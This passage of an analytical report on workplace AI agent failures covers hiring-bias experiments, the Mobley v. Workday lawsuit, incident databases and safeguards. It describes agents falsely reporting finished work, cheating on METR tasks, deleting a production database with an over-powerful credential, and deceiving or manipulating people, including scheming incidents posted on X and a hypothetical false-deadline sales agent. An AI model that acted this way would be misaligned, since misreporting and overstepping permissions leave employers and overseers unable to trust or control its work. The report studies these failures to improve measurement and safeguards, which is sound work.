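The guideline is a rule of thumb for choosing which results to examine more closely. A ratio of 0.70 doesn't prove discrimination, because it doesn't account for applicants' qualifications, show which hiring step produced the gap, or reveal anyone's intent. It also doesn't reflect the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time, even if the agent treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

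A ratio above 0.80 doesn't show that an agent is fair either. Agent B passes 90% of qualified northerners and 100% of qualified southerners, a ratio of 0.90, but all the qualified people it rejects are northerners. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not matter if it is based on small numbers.

### Experiments on hiring

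The largest recent experiment, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), tested language models with a method that economists use on human employers. It used pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and matched them to about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

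The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. An earlier field experiment with 108 large US employers found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap in either direction.

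The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap on either race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. They also used a single prompt, and many of the models are small or inexpensive versions. The results are still good evidence that the direction of bias varies between models, so an employer can't assume that a new model shares the old one's bias or has none.

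Testing one pair of applicants would probably not reveal the gap between White and Black names, because GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, the White-named applicant got the better answer 953 times and the Black-named applicant 443 times, so a difference in a single pair would be the opposite of the overall gap about a third of the time. A tester would need roughly 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The 2.12-point gap would often not violate the four-fifths guideline either, because it lowers the ratio of selection rates below 0.80 only if the model advances fewer than about 11% of the White-named applicants.

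Paired tests like this one detect unequal treatment, but they cannot detect unequal effects that arise from differences in work history, because both applicants in a pair have the same history. A model that showed no gap in this experiment could still reject more disabled applicants by applying the six-month rule. To detect that, an employer would have to compare outcomes for real applicants, where it is harder to tell what caused any difference.

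Other studies have found less uniform results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which several models gave higher scores to applicants with female names but lower scores to comparably qualified applicants with Black male names. Averaging scores for men and women together can hide such a difference. With equal numbers of each, a model that favoured Black women by 4 points and disfavoured Black men by 2 would favour Black applicants by 1 point on average.

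*Can AI Judge You?* also cites conflicting results from India. Rao and colleagues (2025) changed names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts and found no significant effect, but Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often.

Some differences in how models score CVs have nothing to do with race or gender. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared otherwise identical CVs with and without names. The model Gemini-fast gave an underqualified applicant a lower score whenever the CV had a Black, Hispanic or White name. A penalty that is the same for every name is an error, but it doesn't discriminate between those groups.

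The order of CVs can also affect a model's choice. In a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, also cited in *Can AI Judge You?*, models' preferences for one position in a comparison were comparable in size to the demographic effects the audit was measuring. This could lead to discrimination if, for example, an employer lists applicants by surname and certain surnames are more common in one group.

All these experiments tested models that judge documents, not agents that run a hiring process. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026; a different Gao and a different Jiang) came closer to testing agents. It compared a single model call with an exchange between two agents, the first of which saw only the CV and the second only the job advertisement. Over several rounds, the second agent asked about requirements still in doubt, and the first answered with evidence from the CV. Fixed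 rules turned the agents' scores into a decision.

The choice of procedure changed which applications passed. Gao and Jiang ran both procedures three times on 191 borderline applications with GPT-5.5, and adjusted the single call's pass mark so that each procedure passed the same number overall. The single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the agents passed 36, but only 24 applications passed every run of both procedures. An employer who has tested a model with one-word answers therefore can't assume that the result will hold when the same model works as an agent. Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis, so it is unknown whether the change would help or hurt any group, and they warn that their invented CVs are unsuitable for conclusions about fairness.

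An agent could also have an unequal effect before anyone applies. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that staffing agencies and job boards already use language models to match people with vacancies. If such a system shows a vacancy mainly to men, the employer may interview few women even if it treats every applicant alike, and its record of rejections will look fair.

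### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit in this area concerns older screening tools, not agents. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them turned him down. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She found it plausible that the software rejected him for something other than his qualifications, partly because some rejections came within an hour or outside business hours. This timing is better evidence of automation than of bias, since software that only checks for a required certificate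 could also reject applicants that quickly or at those hours.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 the plaintiffs had also asked the court to certify a class action over age, sex, disability and race.

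Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises both filings, gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. A ruling in June had let most of the disputed claims continue, including one that the software penalises people for gaps in their employment history. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* covered that ruling in the summer and prematurely reported that a class action would go ahead.

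The plaintiffs rely heavily on statistics. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, their experts claim that rejections of Black applicants differ from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15. If the calculations are right, chance can't explain the gaps. But the number of standard deviations doesn't measure how large a gap is, because the same gap in rates produces more of them when there are more applicants. Invitation rates of 30% and 21% would differ by 18 standard deviations with about 15,000 applicants in each group, and so would rates of 22% and 21% with 1.1 million in each. The selection rates would be a much better measure of how much the applicants lost.

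Workday replies that employers make the hiring decisions and configure its tools in different ways. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and had no data on age. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the plaintiffs' own experiences are weak evidence that the software caused these outcomes. But the comparison doesn't rebut the statistical claim, which concerns far more applicants.

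The company told ITPro that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at traits such as race or age. That is a good defense against a charge of unequal treatment but a much weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, because a qualification such as unbroken employment can affect groups differently. Duane Morris notes that President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against federal agencies' use of disparate impact, but private plaintiffs like Mobley still rely on it.

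Mobley's lawyers call Workday an "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on an employer's behalf. None of the three disputed features, as the sources describe them, is an AI agent.

| System | What it does | Is it an AI agent? | Evidence of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested | Answer "yes" or "no" about one applicant | No | Small gaps whose direction varies by model |
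| The two-agent procedure of Gao and Jiang | Exchanges questions and evidence before a decision | Partly, since the models run in a loop but mainly exchange messages | Not tested |
| Workday's Candidate Skills Match | Labels the match between a CV and a job, from "strong" to "low" | No, a scoring tool | Disputed in court |
| Workday's Spotlight | Scores how well an application fits a vacancy | No, a scoring tool | Disputed in court |
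| Workday's Fetch | Finds past applicants for new vacancies | No, a search tool | Disputed in court |

There is therefore little evidence about actual hiring agents. An agent could discriminate in the same ways as these tools. It could also discriminate at steps the tools don't have, such as choosing which applicants to remind about a missing document, but none of the experiments above measured this.

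### Where discrimination overlaps with the other failures

A biased ranking is often a defective output too. If a company asks for applicants ranked by bookkeeping experience and the agent puts women below men with the same experience, the list doesn't meet the company's request. But if the company asks for applicants ranked by length of unbroken employment, an accurate list could still discriminate against people who have been ill, and the fault would lie in the task rather than in the agent's work. A list in random order would be defective but wouldn't necessarily discriminate against anyone.

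Worse service to speakers of one dialect can likewise be both an error and discrimination. Suppose an agent answers staff questions about pay and misreads 12% of messages written in one dialect but 3% of the rest. Each misreading is an erroneous action, and the difference between the rates is a discriminatory outcome unless the company can justify it. The *AI Risk Repository* has separate headings for systems that perform unreliably under varying conditions and for unequal performance across groups. A lack of training text in the dialect may explain the gap, but it doesn't justify leaving those employees with wrong answers when the company could send their questions to a person.

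Discrimination can remain even after the agent has corrected every error. If dialect speakers have to rephrase each question twice before they get the right answer, the final records will contain no mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rightly includes increased effort in its definition of unequal performance, because the extra time is a burden on these speakers.

An agent could also manipulate one group more than another. For example, a sales agent rewarded for each subscription might learn that customers over 65 often subscribe when given a false deadline. It might then use false deadlines in 30% of its conversations with them and 5% of its conversations with other customers. Every false deadline is manipulative, and using them more often on older customers is also discriminatory. The agent's functional intent is to get the sale, not to disadvantage older people, since it would drop the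 deadlines if they stopped working. If it cut the rate for older customers to 5%, it would treat the two groups equally but still manipulate people in both.

The categories overlap because each depends on the answer to a different question. An investigator can't learn how different groups fared by comparing the work with the task or by examining evidence of the agent's aims.

When categories overlap, their totals add up to more than the number of incidents. A company can solve this by choosing a main label for its statistics and recording the other labels next to it. Allowing only one label would be worse, because staff would file each misread message in the dialect as an erroneous action, and nobody would have a reason to compare the groups. La Malfa and colleagues matched each of their generated scenarios to the closest category, so discriminatory outcomes, at about 4% of the total, may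 be undercounted for the same reason.

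## What failure studies and incident databases show about frequency

To measure how often agents fail in a particular way, a researcher needs the number of those failures and the number of tasks attempted. Fifty duplicate payments would be far more alarming among a thousand transfers than among a million. Most published figures cover only the failures and give the share in each category. These shares can help an employer decide which checks to build first, but they depend heavily on where the researchers looked and which labels they used.

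### Shares among imagined failures

The most detailed breakdown by category comes from scenarios that a language model wrote for La Malfa and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the researchers' own assessment of how well ten earlier classifications of AI risk covered each category.

| Category | Scenarios | Share of all 8,356 | Rated high or critical in severity | Ten earlier classifications |
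|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 88% | Two cover it fully |
| Defective outputs | 666 | 8.0% | 35% | Six leave it out |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | 4.2% | 89% | Nine cover it fully |
| Manipulative behaviour | 8 | 0.1% | 50% | Two cover it fully |

These four categories make up only 43% of the scenarios, because the rest describe consequences such as lost skills or financial losses. Erroneous actions account for 30.6% of all scenarios, but 71% of those about the agent's own conduct. Conduct and consequences are also hard to separate. An agent that pays an invoice twice has made an error and caused a financial loss, but each scenario went into only one category, and its wording could easily have decided which.

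La Malfa and colleagues call erroneous actions both the most common and the most severe risk. Erroneous actions have the largest number of severe scenarios, but discriminatory outcomes are just as likely to be rated high or critical, and five times as likely to be rated critical (15% against 3%). The same model wrote the scenarios and assigned the severity labels, so the labels don't measure actual damage.

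One of the taxonomy's 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, contains no generated scenarios. The researchers added it because of real incidents. Risks to the functioning of society make up only 0.4% of the scenarios, although seven of the ten earlier classifications cover them fully. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this low share to having started from individual job tasks. Something similar may explain why manipulation is so rare in the scenarios. A model asked what could go wrong when an agent helps prepare a budget may be much more likely to suggest a misread figure than an agent that lies to get the budget approved.

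### Eight scenarios and 86 complaints

Manipulative behaviour accounts for 0.1% of these scenarios, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 86 of their 547 coding failures, or 16%, as "deception". The ratio of these percentages does not measure how manipulative coding agents are compared with other workplace agents.

The definitions differ because "deception" in the coding study covers any unsupported claim of work done, whatever the reason. But adding the 57 fabrication scenarios to the eight manipulation scenarios brings the total to only 65, or 0.8% of the scenarios.

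The 547 failures all concern what coding agents did, so a fairer comparison would leave out scenarios about consequences such as job losses. Leaving them out raises the share to 1.8%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the number of labels each case could have. A coding failure could have several, so an agent that deleted a file and then denied it counted under both headings. A scenario with the same two events could have only one label, probably the one for the deletion. The rest of the gap may arise because one study used scenarios generated by a model and the other used developers' complaints about real failures. People who discover that an agent misled them have a strong reason to complain. These two studies don't show how much of the gap is due to real differences in how agents behave.

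Of the 16,586 issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, 547 (3.3%) described a safety failure. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail in use, because the total leaves out every session in which the agent worked well and the developer had nothing to report.

### Failures that leave an error message

The choice of source can change the picture even when researchers apply the same labels throughout. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems with it. (This is a different Li from the one who led the study of generative AI risks.)

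| Failure | Share in research papers | Share on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| It arose while the agent was carrying out the work. | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| It involved an action, such as a tool call. | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| An external service or tool failed. | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent planned badly. | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived. | 8.6% | 1.0% |

The rows overlap because a failed external service usually also appears in the first two rows. Li and colleagues warn that neither column shows how common these failures are in practice. A failed tool call often produces an error message that a developer can paste into a report. A bad plan may only lead to a mediocre result, which the developer may not notice or may blame on a vague instruction. Researchers may prefer to write about reasoning and planning because those problems seem more general than a broken connection to one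 company's server.

The gap at the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when Li and colleagues weighted projects differently or removed the ten largest, so a few busy projects don't explain it. These checks can't correct for what developers choose to report. Most of the GitHub search also ended in May 2025, so the records provide little information about the newest models.

Li and colleagues attributed 51.7% of the GitHub failures mainly to the agent and 47.5% mainly to conditions outside it, such as an unavailable service. Among actions that failed during execution, 61% were attributed mainly to outside conditions. Counting every failed tool call as an agent's error would therefore blame the agent too often, at least in a collection like this one.

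Al Hasan and Biswas also searched GitHub but excluded six agent frameworks because problems with tools and usage dominated the frameworks' issue trackers. This was sensible for a study of model errors, but it removed many of the failures that Li and colleagues set out to count. The two studies' findings on the role of outside services would therefore differ even if both teams had labelled every case correctly.

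### Screenshots on social media

Some failures appear on social media but never reach a news outlet or an issue tracker. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for terms related to AI and scheming and kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat. They analysed more than 183,000 transcripts and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

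That term is much broader than "scheming", because it includes a single action that goes against the user's intentions, even if the agent hides nothing. The PocketOS deletion could qualify, although the agent told its user what it had done. The 698 incidents therefore cannot all be counted as deception, because some may be unauthorised actions or plain errors.

Incidents per month grew 4.9-fold over the six months, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so growing interest is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Relative to those posts, incidents grew about 2.9-fold. However, posts about scheming don't measure how much people use agents. If the number of tasks people gave agents roughly tripled over the same months, a constant failure rate would account for the rest. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but much weaker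 evidence that agents have become more prone to it.

### Cause and intent in the AI Incident Database

Incident databases cover far more than coding, but they rely mainly on news reports. Users of the AI Incident Database submit incidents with supporting reports, and editors review the submissions. Software then labels many incidents with the scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which includes three codes for causes.

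| Code | What it records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether the main cause appears to be an AI system or a human | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Whether the problem arose before or after people began using the system | After 958, before 22, other 8 |

Each row adds up to 988 incidents, which is only part of the database. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues had already collected 1,256 incidents from it in November 2025.

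Labellers attributed 71% of the incidents to AI and coded 42% as intentional, but these figures don't show that AI systems often set out to do harm, because neither code records who had the intention. Suppose a fraudster clones Alice's voice and phones the clerk to demand a transfer. A labeller could name AI as the cause, since the software produced the harmful content, and call the outcome intentional, since the fraudster wanted the money. The record would then combine "AI" with "intentional" even though no AI system had an aim of its own.

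At least 127 incidents must be both intentional and caused by AI, because 416 are intentional and only 289 have a cause other than AI. The published totals don't show what happened in those incidents, so anyone looking for manipulative agents would have to read the cases.

The scheme's subject headings are more informative. The heading for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation has 193 incidents, but it covers people who use AI against others. Agents that deceive in pursuit of their own goals belong under the heading for AI safety, failures and limitations, which has 261 incidents. Of these, 253 are under the sub-heading "lack of capability or robustness". If each incident has only one sub-heading, the other four sub-headings, including the one for AI pursuing its own goals, share at most eight incidents.

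Manipulation by agents could still account for 1% or more of real incidents. A labeller who reads that an agent gave someone false information can file the case under "false or misleading information" (105 incidents) without asking why the agent did it. The intent code is also only as reliable as the news report it is based on, and news reports seldom contain evidence of why an agent acted as it did. The word "rogue" in a headline about PocketOS, for example, is not evidence of what the agent was aiming at.

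### Machine-assisted labels in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's incident monitor depends even more on software. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes how a commercial service, Event Registry, follows news worldwide, groups articles into incidents and classifies the harms with machine learning. When Ledford collected his data in August 2024, the monitor took each headline and summary from the article whose outlet had the most web traffic. It could therefore repeat a popular outlet's misunderstanding of an event that a specialist publication had reported correctly.

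Entries now also include AI-generated text that explains why the monitor classifies an event as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, or a hazard, meaning that it plausibly could. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* covers a survey by the security company SailPoint, in which 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour, including unauthorised access to systems. The headline refers to incidents, but the explanation classifies the entry as a hazard because "no actual incident is described". The monitor made the opposite mistake when it listed the desktop experiments on blind goal pursuit as an incident, although they harmed no one. Counts of agent incidents based on the monitor are therefore likely to miss some real incidents and include some events that caused no harm.

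SailPoint's 80% is a reason to investigate further, but not a failure rate. The company sells products that control access to computer systems, so it benefits if customers worry about agents. The figure also counts companies rather than tasks. If each company gave its agents 100 tasks, a failure in one task out of 62 would be enough for 80% of companies to see at least one. With 10,000 tasks each, one failure in about 6,200 would produce the same headline. (Both calculations assume that failures are independent and equally likely everywhere.)

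### How many incidents happen at work

Ledford also tried to find out how often AI had harmed workers. He found 600 US incidents in the OECD's monitor between January 2023 and August 2024 that listed workers among those affected. The monitor classed 35% of them as future threats, meaning the harm had not yet happened.

The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace". Of the 126 matches, Ledford judged 57 (8% of the database) to be about AI's effects on labour. A little over a year later, de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues classified 286 of 1,256 incidents (23%) as having occurred at work.

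The share may have grown, but the two studies also had different criteria. Ledford looked for AI that had harmed workers or put their well-being at risk. de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to find incidents in which someone used AI for work. The case of a lawyer who files invented citations clearly meets the second criterion but less clearly the first. Neither study was limited to agents. The incidents since 2013 include Amazon's use of software to dismiss delivery drivers.

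The abstract of the study by de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues mentions 1,524 reports of incidents in which AI did occupational tasks, but several reports can describe the same incident. The main text counts 1,387 news articles about 286 workplace incidents, almost five per incident, and analyses 214 incidents that matched a list of tasks workers had rated. Counting articles instead of incidents would give far more weight to famous failures, even though an invented citation does the same damage however many newspapers cover it.

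The study found that 83.6% of the 214 incidents stemmed from a mismatch between the AI system and what workers wanted. The researchers had surveyed 202 workers about the traits they would prefer for particular tasks, such as "practical" or "imaginative". GPT-5 then read news coverage of each incident and judged whether the system had shown the opposite trait and whether the incident would have happened without it.

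The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". This is close to just describing an error. An assistant that invents a court case, for example, is not precise enough, and most lawyers would want it to be more precise. The finding shows that many workplace incidents involve poor work, but it is weaker evidence of what caused it.

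de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers. To do so, they compared workers' preferences with those of 197 developers in the United States, who had not necessarily built any of the systems involved. A developer's answer in a survey is weak evidence of why another company's product failed. The researchers themselves note that their data favour newsworthy and American cases, and they acknowledge that their method can't establish causes as an experiment would.

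### What companies report about themselves

Researchers would depend less on the press if companies published their own failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how far companies do so. They combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, and merged duplicate records, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. They also examined filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which listed companies must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

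For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had submitted filings before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

These results cover AI of every kind, including Tesla's driver assistance. They also cover only company filings, and a company might describe a failure on its blog instead. A duplicate payment of a few thousand pounds would be too small to interest investors. The low figure is still a reason not to treat a company's silence as evidence that nothing went wrong. This may apply especially to employers, because companies that only used an AI system had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied it.

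Publicity also affects which companies appear. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Large companies have more users and so more opportunities to fail, but they also attract more journalists. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. The study left out some well-known developers, including OpenAI, because they did not file with the commission. OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

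Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label the incidents, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's in a sample of 100. This suggests a model can apply such a scheme consistently. But the model worked from the incident records and the articles they cited, so its labels could match the human coder's and still be wrong if a journalist misunderstood the event.

### How the categories change the count

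In the earlier example, the clerk's agent reported "All 40 accounts checked" even though the bank's register had stopped responding at the twelfth lookup. The sources described so far would probably count this event in quite different ways.

| Source | Probable treatment of the false report |
|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | A defective output, or manipulative behaviour if the agent aimed at the clerk's belief |
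| Al Hasan and Biswas | Deception, if the clerk were a developer and reported it publicly |
| Li and colleagues | Two failures: the register's, which is outside the agent's control, and the agent's |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | A scheming-related incident, if the clerk posted convincing evidence on X |
| AI Incident Database | False or misleading information, or lack of capability, if the press covered it |
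| OECD | An incident if someone suffered harm, or a hazard if the payments happened to be correct |

Li and colleagues split records in this way throughout, and drew their 1,196 failures from only 467 issues and code changes. Allmendinger and colleagues instead counted an event and any later lawsuits as one incident. Both methods are reasonable, but their totals can't be added together.

La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify five risks each under three taxonomies, which gave 130 classifications per taxonomy. Under MIT's seven domains, 52% of the classifications fell into one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The same domain contains 26% of the labelled incidents in the AI Incident Database. The share was probably higher in the workers' test because most of the risks there involved agents failing at their jobs, which is only one part of what MIT's scheme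 was meant to cover. A category that contains half of all cases gives an employer little help in choosing safeguards.

The test is weaker evidence that the researchers' own taxonomy is the best alternative. Workers gave it 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, against 5.46 for the earlier taxonomy of generative AI risks. They preferred it in 54 comparisons and the earlier one in 30, with 46 ties. The advantage is modest, and the researchers ran the test themselves. Workers found a suitable category at least 96% of the time under all three schemes, so being able to place a case doesn't show that a scheme separates cases usefully.

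The ten earlier classifications may have affected older statistics in a similar way. Most had a full category for discrimination but not for erroneous actions, so a team using them would have had an obvious place to record a biased decision but might have recorded a misread invoice only under a general heading for inaccuracy.

The number of risk categories a study uses can change its result. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings using MIT's 24 detailed risk types and found that companies had never disclosed the relevant type in 50% of cases. The figure fell to 42% with the seven broad domains, and to 26% when they counted any mention of harm from AI as a match.

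### Rates from tests

Tests have a known denominator because researchers know how many tasks they set. Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents' work reports has one too, although it drew on real conversations. Its figure of 37% is therefore better evidence of how often agents make unsupported claims than the 86 complaints on GitHub, but it applies only to the developers who shared their conversations.

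A test result also depends on the mix of tasks. In the 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misleading conduct was 2% in neutral tasks and 37% in tasks with added pressure or incentives. If one task in 20 at the clerk's company involved such pressure or incentives, the expected rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 37%, or just under 4%. If half the tasks did, it would be almost 20%. An employer that uses either test result to estimate its own rate, without knowing its mix of tasks, could be far off.

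Researchers must also decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and tasks of this length are beyond its time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the tasks are within its time horizon. If the researchers discard the four runs in which it cheated, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the tasks are exactly at its time horizon.

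METR doesn't consider its June figures robust, so none of the three is a reliable measure of the model's true ability. The lowest is probably the most relevant to an employer, because an agent that cheats on a task has not done the work. But an employer is more likely to notice an honest failure than a cheating run. Recording cheating separately would preserve this distinction, which a single time-horizon figure can't show.

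## Safeguards and legal responsibility for each kind of failure

Cheating, honest failure and the other kinds of failure each need different safeguards. For example, a measure that prevents nearly every mistaken deletion may do nothing about false reports.

| Safeguard | Works best against | Does little for |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Erroneous and unauthorised actions | False reports, which an agent can write with read-only access |
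| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Erroneous actions that destroy data | Payments and leaks that nobody can take back |
| Checks against source records | Defective outputs and false reports | Accurate statements that the agent selects to mislead |
| Limits on messages, and monitoring of them | Manipulative behaviour | Mistaken actions that involve no message |
| Comparison across groups | Discriminatory outcomes | Errors that affect every group equally |

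### Matching the safeguard to the cause

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, though they don't improve its judgement. An agent whose token cannot delete a database is stopped whether it has misjudged the deletion or knows the deletion is forbidden, so permissions are useful even when nobody can establish why an agent acted. They fail if the agent can get a more powerful credential, as happened at PocketOS.

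A delay on deletions helps only if it applies to the route the agent uses, and Railway's did not. A backup is separate only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Someone also has to test restoring it occasionally, because backups can fail unnoticed for weeks, as Wu's did.

Plain instructions are also worth trying because they take almost no effort to write. They sharply reduced both the cheating Ghosh measured and the blind goal-directedness Shayegani and colleagues measured. But Claude Opus 4 still showed blind goal-directedness in about a fifth of the tasks, which is far too often for work where a mistake could destroy data. An employer should therefore use instructions in addition to software limits.

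None of this prevents a defective output. Somebody has to compare the work with its source records to catch one, and checking a sample can be enough to show that the work is unreliable. If ten of a report's 200 figures are wrong, a clerk who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only one figure is wrong, her chance is 10%. A sample with no errors is decent evidence against widespread errors but weak evidence that any particular figure is right, so she should check the figures that matter most as well as a random selection.

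Employers should use more than one kind of check. In Ghosh's paper, an AI judge caught cheating that fixed rules missed, and in Wu's, a user noticed faults that thousands of automatic tests had missed.

False reports of finished work have a simpler remedy. The scaffold can count the successful lookups itself and print "12 of 40 returned a result" next to the agent's summary. The clerk then sees the gap whether the agent misread the results or concealed them.

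Checking facts is less effective against manipulation, because an agent can mislead with true statements. The employer can instead limit what the agent can say and to whom. For example, the purchasing software could insert the delivery date from the supplier's table, so that the agent can comment on the date but not change it. If an agent could not open new accounts, it would also find it much harder to invent supporters the way the Mythos 5 agent did.

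Employers can also remove an agent's reason to mislead. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested misled people far more often under added pressures or incentives. An employer that stops rewarding an agent for approvals might therefore reduce misleading conduct, although the study didn't test that change in a real workplace. Monitoring is still necessary, and it works best when the monitor checks whether what the agent tells people changes when it needs something from them.

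Discrimination can persist despite all these measures, so the employer also needs to compare results across groups, both before it introduces the agent and while the agent is in use. This requires some record of who belongs to which group. If a company deletes applicants' ages to avoid bias, it can no longer check whether older applicants do worse.

### Confirmation requests that people approve unread

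Confirmation steps seem to protect against most of these failures, since a person can stop a mistaken or unauthorised payment. The protection weakens if people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading them. Reid and colleagues list a related failure, in which oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

The objection is strong when an agent asks for approval of everything. Suppose the clerk has 20 minutes a day for approvals and the agent sends 200 requests. She has six seconds for each, barely enough to read the supplier's name. If the agent asks only about new account numbers and payments over £5,000, she might receive ten requests and have two minutes for each.

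Suppose she catches 10% of harmful payment requests when she spends six seconds on each, and 80% when she spends two minutes. If the ten requests include three quarters of the harmful ones, she stops 60% of all harmful requests instead of 10%. Asking her less often is worse only if the rule selects fewer than one in eight of the harmful requests. These rates are invented, but a company could measure its own by inserting a few requests that should be refused.

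If the agent writes the approval request, a mistaken agent will describe the payment it believes it is making, and a manipulative one can write whatever will get the request approved. Software should therefore fill in the amount, the account holder and the effect of the command from the bank's or provider's own records. A request that read "This volume holds the live customer database" would have been hard to approve by accident.

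Confirmation also becomes less reliable if people lose the skills they need to judge what they approve, a loss that La Malfa and colleagues warn about. This is a reason not to treat a signature as proof of a check. Otherwise, the clerk, who had six seconds to decide, could look responsible for the decision because the record shows her approval.

### What "defective" means in EU product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even without proof that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A badly written report is therefore not defective in this legal sense, although it is in the everyday sense.

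The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that whether a product is defective depends on the safety that the public at large may expect, not on its fitness for use. An agent that writes useless summaries is therefore a poor product but not necessarily a defective one.

Software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, counts as a product, but information does not. An agent that produced a faulty report can therefore be a product, even though the report's content is not.

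The directive also covers only some losses, and most of the failures in an accounts office fall outside it.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A person suffers physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. | Yes |
| The agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses both for work and at home. | Yes |
| The agent deletes family photographs that their owner never uses for work. | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
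| The agent deletes files that a freelancer uses both for work and at home. | No |
| The agent deletes a company's customer database. | No |
| The agent pays an invoice twice. | No, because the only loss is money |

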